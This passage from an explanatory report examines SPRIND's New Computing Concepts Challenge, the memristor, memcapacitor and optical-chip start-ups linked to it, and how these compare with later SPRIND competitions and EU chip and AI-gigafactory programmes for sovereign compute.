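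SPRIND began testing the technology in 2021, before the challenge, in a step it calls validation, for which it usually pays up to €200,000. It concluded that the memristor met the requirements for a storage medium. During the challenge, the researchers tested structures for neuromorphic computing, but SPRIND has not published the results. MemLog followed in the spring of 2023, before the challenge ended, to develop and sell the components and software for them.

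idw's *From Research Lab to Startup*, a press release from early 2025, calls Krüger's Dresden start-up Techifab and does not mention MemLog. The two are clearly connected. SPRIND's profile of MemLog includes a photograph of a chip labelled "Tech Fab", and SPRIND calls the component the "TiF memristor", where "TiF" is probably short for Techifab. Either the company changed its name or two companies share the technology. According to idw, the start-up received millions of euros from SPRIND. The usual validation contract and the limit for the challenge's first stage add up to only €450,000, so most of the money probably came from other SPRIND funding.

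In an undated profile, SPRIND wrote that MemLog's first components were available and that the company was looking for its first users in fields such as the car industry, medical technology and energy supply. By the time of the press release, Krüger had a prototype with 32 memristors and planned one with more than 200. She said her team had shown that memristors could multiply matrices, the operation in the worked example. The team was also testing the chip with the technical university in Freiberg. In those tests, the chip reportedly detected very small changes and predicted wear accurately. The release gives no error rate or energy consumption, and there are no known public accounts of paying customers.

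Thirty-two memristors can store at most 32 weights, and fewer if the design needs two devices for each weight that can be positive or negative. The network layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs would need 90,000 weights. A sensor that monitors one machine for wear may need only a very small network, and it would benefit from analysing the data on the spot. Such a sensor is therefore a much more plausible first product than the more efficient data centres that the press release also mentions.

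## What did it add to German and European plans for their own AI computing?

The challenge gave Germany and Europe new chip designs and software, but no known computing capacity. How much that matters depends on which kind of independence they want. "Sovereign compute" means computing capacity and chip technology that a country or the EU can obtain and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The term combines three aims:

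- Owning data centres, so that no foreign company or government can cut off access to them. The chips inside may still come from abroad.
- Manufacturing chips, so that deliveries continue in a crisis. The factory may still depend on foreign technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, is a partner in the new plant in Dresden, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP.
- Owning designs, so that a European company decides who may use a chip's technology and earns money from it. A factory in Asia may still make the chip.

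The challenge mainly addressed the third aim. It paid each team up to €250,000 for concepts and prototype software, and teams didn't have to show that a European factory could make their chips.

### Could Europe build the new designs itself?

European factories can't make the most advanced conventional chips, but SPRIND hopes that some unconventional chips won't need such advanced factories. Its clearest example is Akhetonics, a start-up it funded separately from the challenge. In SPRIND's *Let there be light*, co-founder Leonardo del Bino says the company plans optical chips with structures of about 130 nanometres, and that Europe already has tens of factories that can make them. SPRIND says it supports the company partly because the chips could be developed and built in Europe.

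A coarse manufacturing process can be enough for optical chips because the wavelength of light limits how small their components can be. The infrared light in fibre-optic cables has a wavelength of around 1,500 nanometres, so optical components gain much less than transistors from finer manufacturing. For the same reason, far fewer optical components than transistors fit on a chip.

Akhetonics wants to process data entirely as light, without converting it to electrical signals and back. This is difficult because a processor needs one signal to switch another, and light beams normally pass through each other without effect. In February 2024 the company demonstrated an all-optical processor that handles two bits at a time, enough for the numbers 0 to 3. This showed that the principle works, but AI would need a vastly larger machine. The founders see routers and network switches as the first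 use, because their data already arrives as light. Akhetonics raised €6 million in November 2024.

A chip designer with a factory nearby still needs the factory to agree to any unusual materials, and also needs design software and buyers. Two of the leading suppliers of that software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. SEMRON now wants to put its memcapacitors into 3D flash memory, and none of the large manufacturers of that memory is European. If the plan works, SEMRON will own a European design that others make in Asia or the United States.

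That could still be a very good business. Britain's Arm licenses processor designs for nearly all smartphones without owning a chip factory. But control over a design can leave Europe even when the engineers stay, as happened when the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016.

### SPRIND's first attempt at an analog computer

SPRIND was working on unconventional computers before the challenge. For more than two years it supported Bernd Ulmann, a professor who wanted to put an analog computer on a chip of a few square millimetres, with a digital computer to program it.

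Such a machine solves an equation by behaving like the quantity the equation describes. Its basic part is an integrator, a circuit whose output voltage is the running total of its input. To solve dy/dt = −0.5y, a user multiplies the integrator's output by −0.5 and feeds it back into the input. If the voltage starts at 1 volt, it falls to about 0.61 volts after one unit of time, without a processor carrying out instructions. Larger problems need more integrators, which all work at the same time. The project therefore suited the differential equations that SPRIND later mentioned in its call.

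SPRIND planned to continue the work in a subsidiary, Analog Intelligence. But Ulmann's company, anabrid, also received money from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which wanted anabrid's technology for research on quantum and hybrid computers. As SPRIND's *A square millimeter of future* explains, the parties abandoned the subsidiary's plans in June 2022 because of this double funding, and anabrid concentrated on its work for DLR.

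SPRIND announced the challenge a month later. It has not described the challenge as a replacement, and the technology survived with support from another public funder. Still, the episode shows that German agencies were supporting the same idea without agreeing in advance who would pay for which part.

### The 2023 strategy paper

In November 2023, four months after the challenge ended, SPRIND put its results into a proposal for national AI policy. The proposal, *Beitrag zu einer KI-Strategie für Deutschland* (2023) ("Contribution to an AI Strategy for Germany"), recommends competitions for AI applications, pools of industrial data, support for open-source language models, and more computing capacity together with new hardware.

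SPRIND wanted to expand existing supercomputing centres with conventional AI chips first. Germany had too little capacity, and the necessary Nvidia processors came mainly from the United States. In the medium term, SPRIND wanted Germany to develop its own AI hardware for niches that no one had filled, or where the hardware could be at least ten times as efficient as the state of the art. It proposed speeding up the challenge projects with that tenfold target, and using their compilers to help build an industry around memristors.

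A high target makes sense because conventional chips keep improving. If their efficiency doubled every two years, a design with a tenfold lead at the start of a four-year development would be only 2.5 times better at the end. SEMRON's stated 20-fold improvement would meet the target if a finished chip achieves it.

SPRIND also wrote that "digital sovereignty" had not been enough to establish large European cloud providers, so German AI companies needed a different business model, for example one based on specialised industrial data. The same applies to chips, since few customers will pay more for a slower processor just because a German company designed it.

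But SPRIND had an interest in the advice it gave. According to the paper, MemLog is a SPRIND subsidiary, so the agency was recommending an industry in which it owned a company. It also offered to run the proposed competitions itself. In SPRIND's 2023/24 report, Laguna and Ramge criticised a similar conflict of interest among researchers who advise the government on a field and then apply for the resulting funding.

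### From new hardware to better use of existing hardware

SPRIND's next large computing competition, the Composite Learning Challenge, is about training AI models across many separate machines of different types rather than developing new hardware. SPRIND set aside up to €12 million for it. Johannes Otterbach, who ran the competition, told Science|Business that no company in the EU bought 16,000 graphics processors at once, as Meta did, and that European organisations instead bought "100 GPUs here, a few 100 there".

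In one method, each site trains its own copy of a model and regularly combines its changes with those from the other sites. The data can stay where it is, but the connection between the sites becomes a bottleneck. A model with a billion 16-bit weights occupies 2 gigabytes, which take 16 seconds to send over a line that carries one gigabit per second. If a training step takes one second and the sites exchange their weights after every step, the processors spend most of their time waiting. Exchanging them every 500 steps cuts the waiting to about 3% of the time, but the copies diverge between exchanges. Teams also have to cope with slower machines, incompatible chips and sites that drop out.

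SPRIND's *Expanding the Boundaries of Decentralized AI Model Training* (2025) reports that more than 50 teams applied. Seven started, each with up to €530,000 for the first year. One was SEMRON, the only known participant in both competitions, which entered with an open-source framework called AETHER. According to SPRIND's *Composite Learning*, the jury chose two teams on 29 October 2026 for the third and final stage: SymphonyLearn, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, and CambridgeFlower, from the University of Cambridge and the company Flower Labs. SEMRON is therefore no longer competing. The two remaining teams can receive up to €600,000 each, and the competition ends in July 2027.

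In April 2026 SPRIND launched a much larger competition, the €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge, to create European laboratories that can compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Tech.eu's *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms* lists more efficient training methods and new model architectures among the approaches SPRIND wanted. On 17 July, SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams. Each can get up to €3 million in the first stage, which runs until February 2027. Up to six teams then get €8 million each, and up to three of those get another €15.5 million:

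10 × €3 million + 6 × €8 million + 3 × €15.5 million = €124.5 million

The strategy paper's tenfold target returned here, as teams had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as energy consumption or the amount of data needed. But they can achieve it with better algorithms, and SPRIND's summary of their projects doesn't include a new kind of processor. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the teams, and this one is probably Weight Space Labs. A European laboratory that succeeds this way will own its models, but may still run them on American chips.

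SPRIND returned to hardware in September 2026, when it and NADI, a new Dutch innovation agency, committed €40 million over 20 months to a Chip Design Challenge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI*, reports that small teams are to use AI to shorten chip design from years to weeks. SPRIND had already recommended AI-assisted chip design in its 2023 paper. The new challenge is the closest thing to a successor to the New Computing Concepts Challenge, but its goal is faster design, and the chips may be conventional. Faster design would help companies such as SEMRON test more versions, though a factory would still need months to make each one.

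### How does this compare with Europe's larger programmes?

The EU adopted its Chips Act in 2023 to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Parliament's briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the results as mixed. The EU accounts for less than 10% of production and depends heavily on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips. The law established a shared design platform and five pilot lines, which are small factories for trying out new processes. But it concentrated too much on large chip plants and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The European Commission proposed a revision on 3 June 2026.

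The EU is now also putting more money into chip design. Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reports a new programme for start-ups in the field, where European companies earn less than 1% of global revenue. SPRIND identified a gap in 2022, but its competition was far too small to close it.

Most of the money for AI computing is meant for data centres. Europe has 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, and in July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the plan at about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed at the time. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would still come from America. The Commission wants the sites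 to operate by mid-2028, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026).

| Programme | Public money | Aim | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Computing Concepts | Up to €3.5 million in the first stage | New computer designs | Completed in July 2023 |
| Composite Learning | Up to €12 million | Training on scattered machines | Two teams left, ends July 2027 |
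| Chip Design Challenge | €40 million | Faster chip design | Announced in September 2026 |
| Next Frontier AI | €125 million | New AI laboratories | Ten teams, first stage until February 2027 |
| EU chip-design programme | €525 million | Chip-design start-ups | Announced in November 2026 |
| AI gigafactories | About €10 billion planned | Data centres | Companies preparing bids |

Companies are interested in the gigafactories, but some doubt the terms. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the German contenders. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton in November. In the same month, Telekom was expanding its sold-out AI centre in Munich to 20 megawatts for almost €250 million. Demand for a centre of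 that size doesn't prove that a gigafactory would find customers for 100,000 chips. Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, set conditions for a gigafactory because he expected the EU's terms to leave it with too little work, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*.

Those 100,000 chips would also draw 150 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the server. Hardware ten times as efficient could do the same work on 15 megawatts, less power than the Munich centre has. This is the strongest link between saving energy and sovereignty, because a region short of grid connections could run far more computing on the power it has.

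However, the known teams from the challenge mainly aimed to run trained models on equipment such as phones and sensors, not to design hardware for the gigafactories, where the EU wants to train large models. If their designs succeed, they will reduce Europe's dependence on foreign data centres in another way, by letting models run on phones and factory machines instead.

Security was the motive for a smaller German initiative. In November 2023, the Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cybersecurity research, called for a nine-month preliminary study of new computer designs, and it planned a large research competition afterwards. According to Cyberagentur's *Computer Technology through Brain-Inspired hardware?* (2023), the agency wanted to know whether neuromorphic chips and even laboratory-grown nerve cells could encrypt data more efficiently, or would create new vulnerabilities. This fills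 a gap in SPRIND's call, which asked about energy, time and space but not security, even though a country gains little control by designing its own chips if it can't secure them.

### Q.ANT's route to a public computing centre

In July 2025 the Stuttgart company Q.ANT delivered a processor that computes with light to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Unlike Akhetonics' digital design, it is analog and works as a co-processor, taking over certain calculations from an ordinary computer. Q.ANT called it the first analog optical co-processor in a working supercomputing centre. It has no known connection with SPRIND's challenge.

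In its announcement, published by AIwire as *Q.ANT Delivers Photonic Co-Processor to LRZ* (2025), Q.ANT promises much higher performance and lower energy use but gives no measurements. The company also says that its optical chip generates no heat and needs no costly cooling. Even if the chip's heat is negligible, the lasers, converters and conventional electronics around it still use power. The useful figure is the energy the whole server needs to complete a task, compared with a modern graphics processor at the same accuracy. LRZ planned to develop such benchmarks, with tests in AI, image recognition and physics simulations.

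Q.ANT got further than any known team from the challenge, although delivery for testing does not amount to usable capacity. It had three advantages. It runs its own pilot line with a Stuttgart research institute, so it can make and revise chips without waiting for a large manufacturer. The federal research ministry has supported it for years, and its chief executive called this long-term commitment instrumental. A public computing centre was also willing to install its unfinished technology.

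### Are small early bets worth making?

The case for these studies is that nobody knows which design will work, and finding out on paper is cheap. Suppose a €250,000 study has a 1% chance of leading to a technology worth €100 million. Its expected value is €1 million, four times its cost, even though 99 out of 100 such studies would not lead to a technology. The failed studies may still train engineers who can judge or improve foreign chips.

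This calculation leaves out the cost of all the work after the study. Black Semiconductor, a German company that connects chips with light, has received almost €280 million for its technology and factory, according to its entry in SPRIND's 2026 booklet. That is 80 times the maximum SPRIND could have spent on all 14 teams in the first stage. Europe gets much less from its early funding if nobody pays for the later steps, or if a foreign buyer does. Laguna and Ramge similarly wrote that Europe would get no start-up ecosystem for computer hardware without large initial state investments.

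Funding for those steps has improved since the challenge. SPRIND can now invest directly in companies alongside private investors, and its development funding can reach €35 million in individual cases. That could pay for several generations of prototypes, though not for a large factory.

Finding a first customer may be harder. Technology Industries of Finland, a trade association, argued in Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026) that the revised law should start with demand. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists innovation procurement, in which public bodies buy new technology early, among the Commission's preferred measures. Germany already does this for quantum computers. A company in SPRIND's booklet is building a mobile quantum computer under contract to the Cyberagentur, for delivery by 2027. A similar order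 for a memristor or memcapacitor chip would give its developer income, a deadline and a customer who measures whether the chip works.
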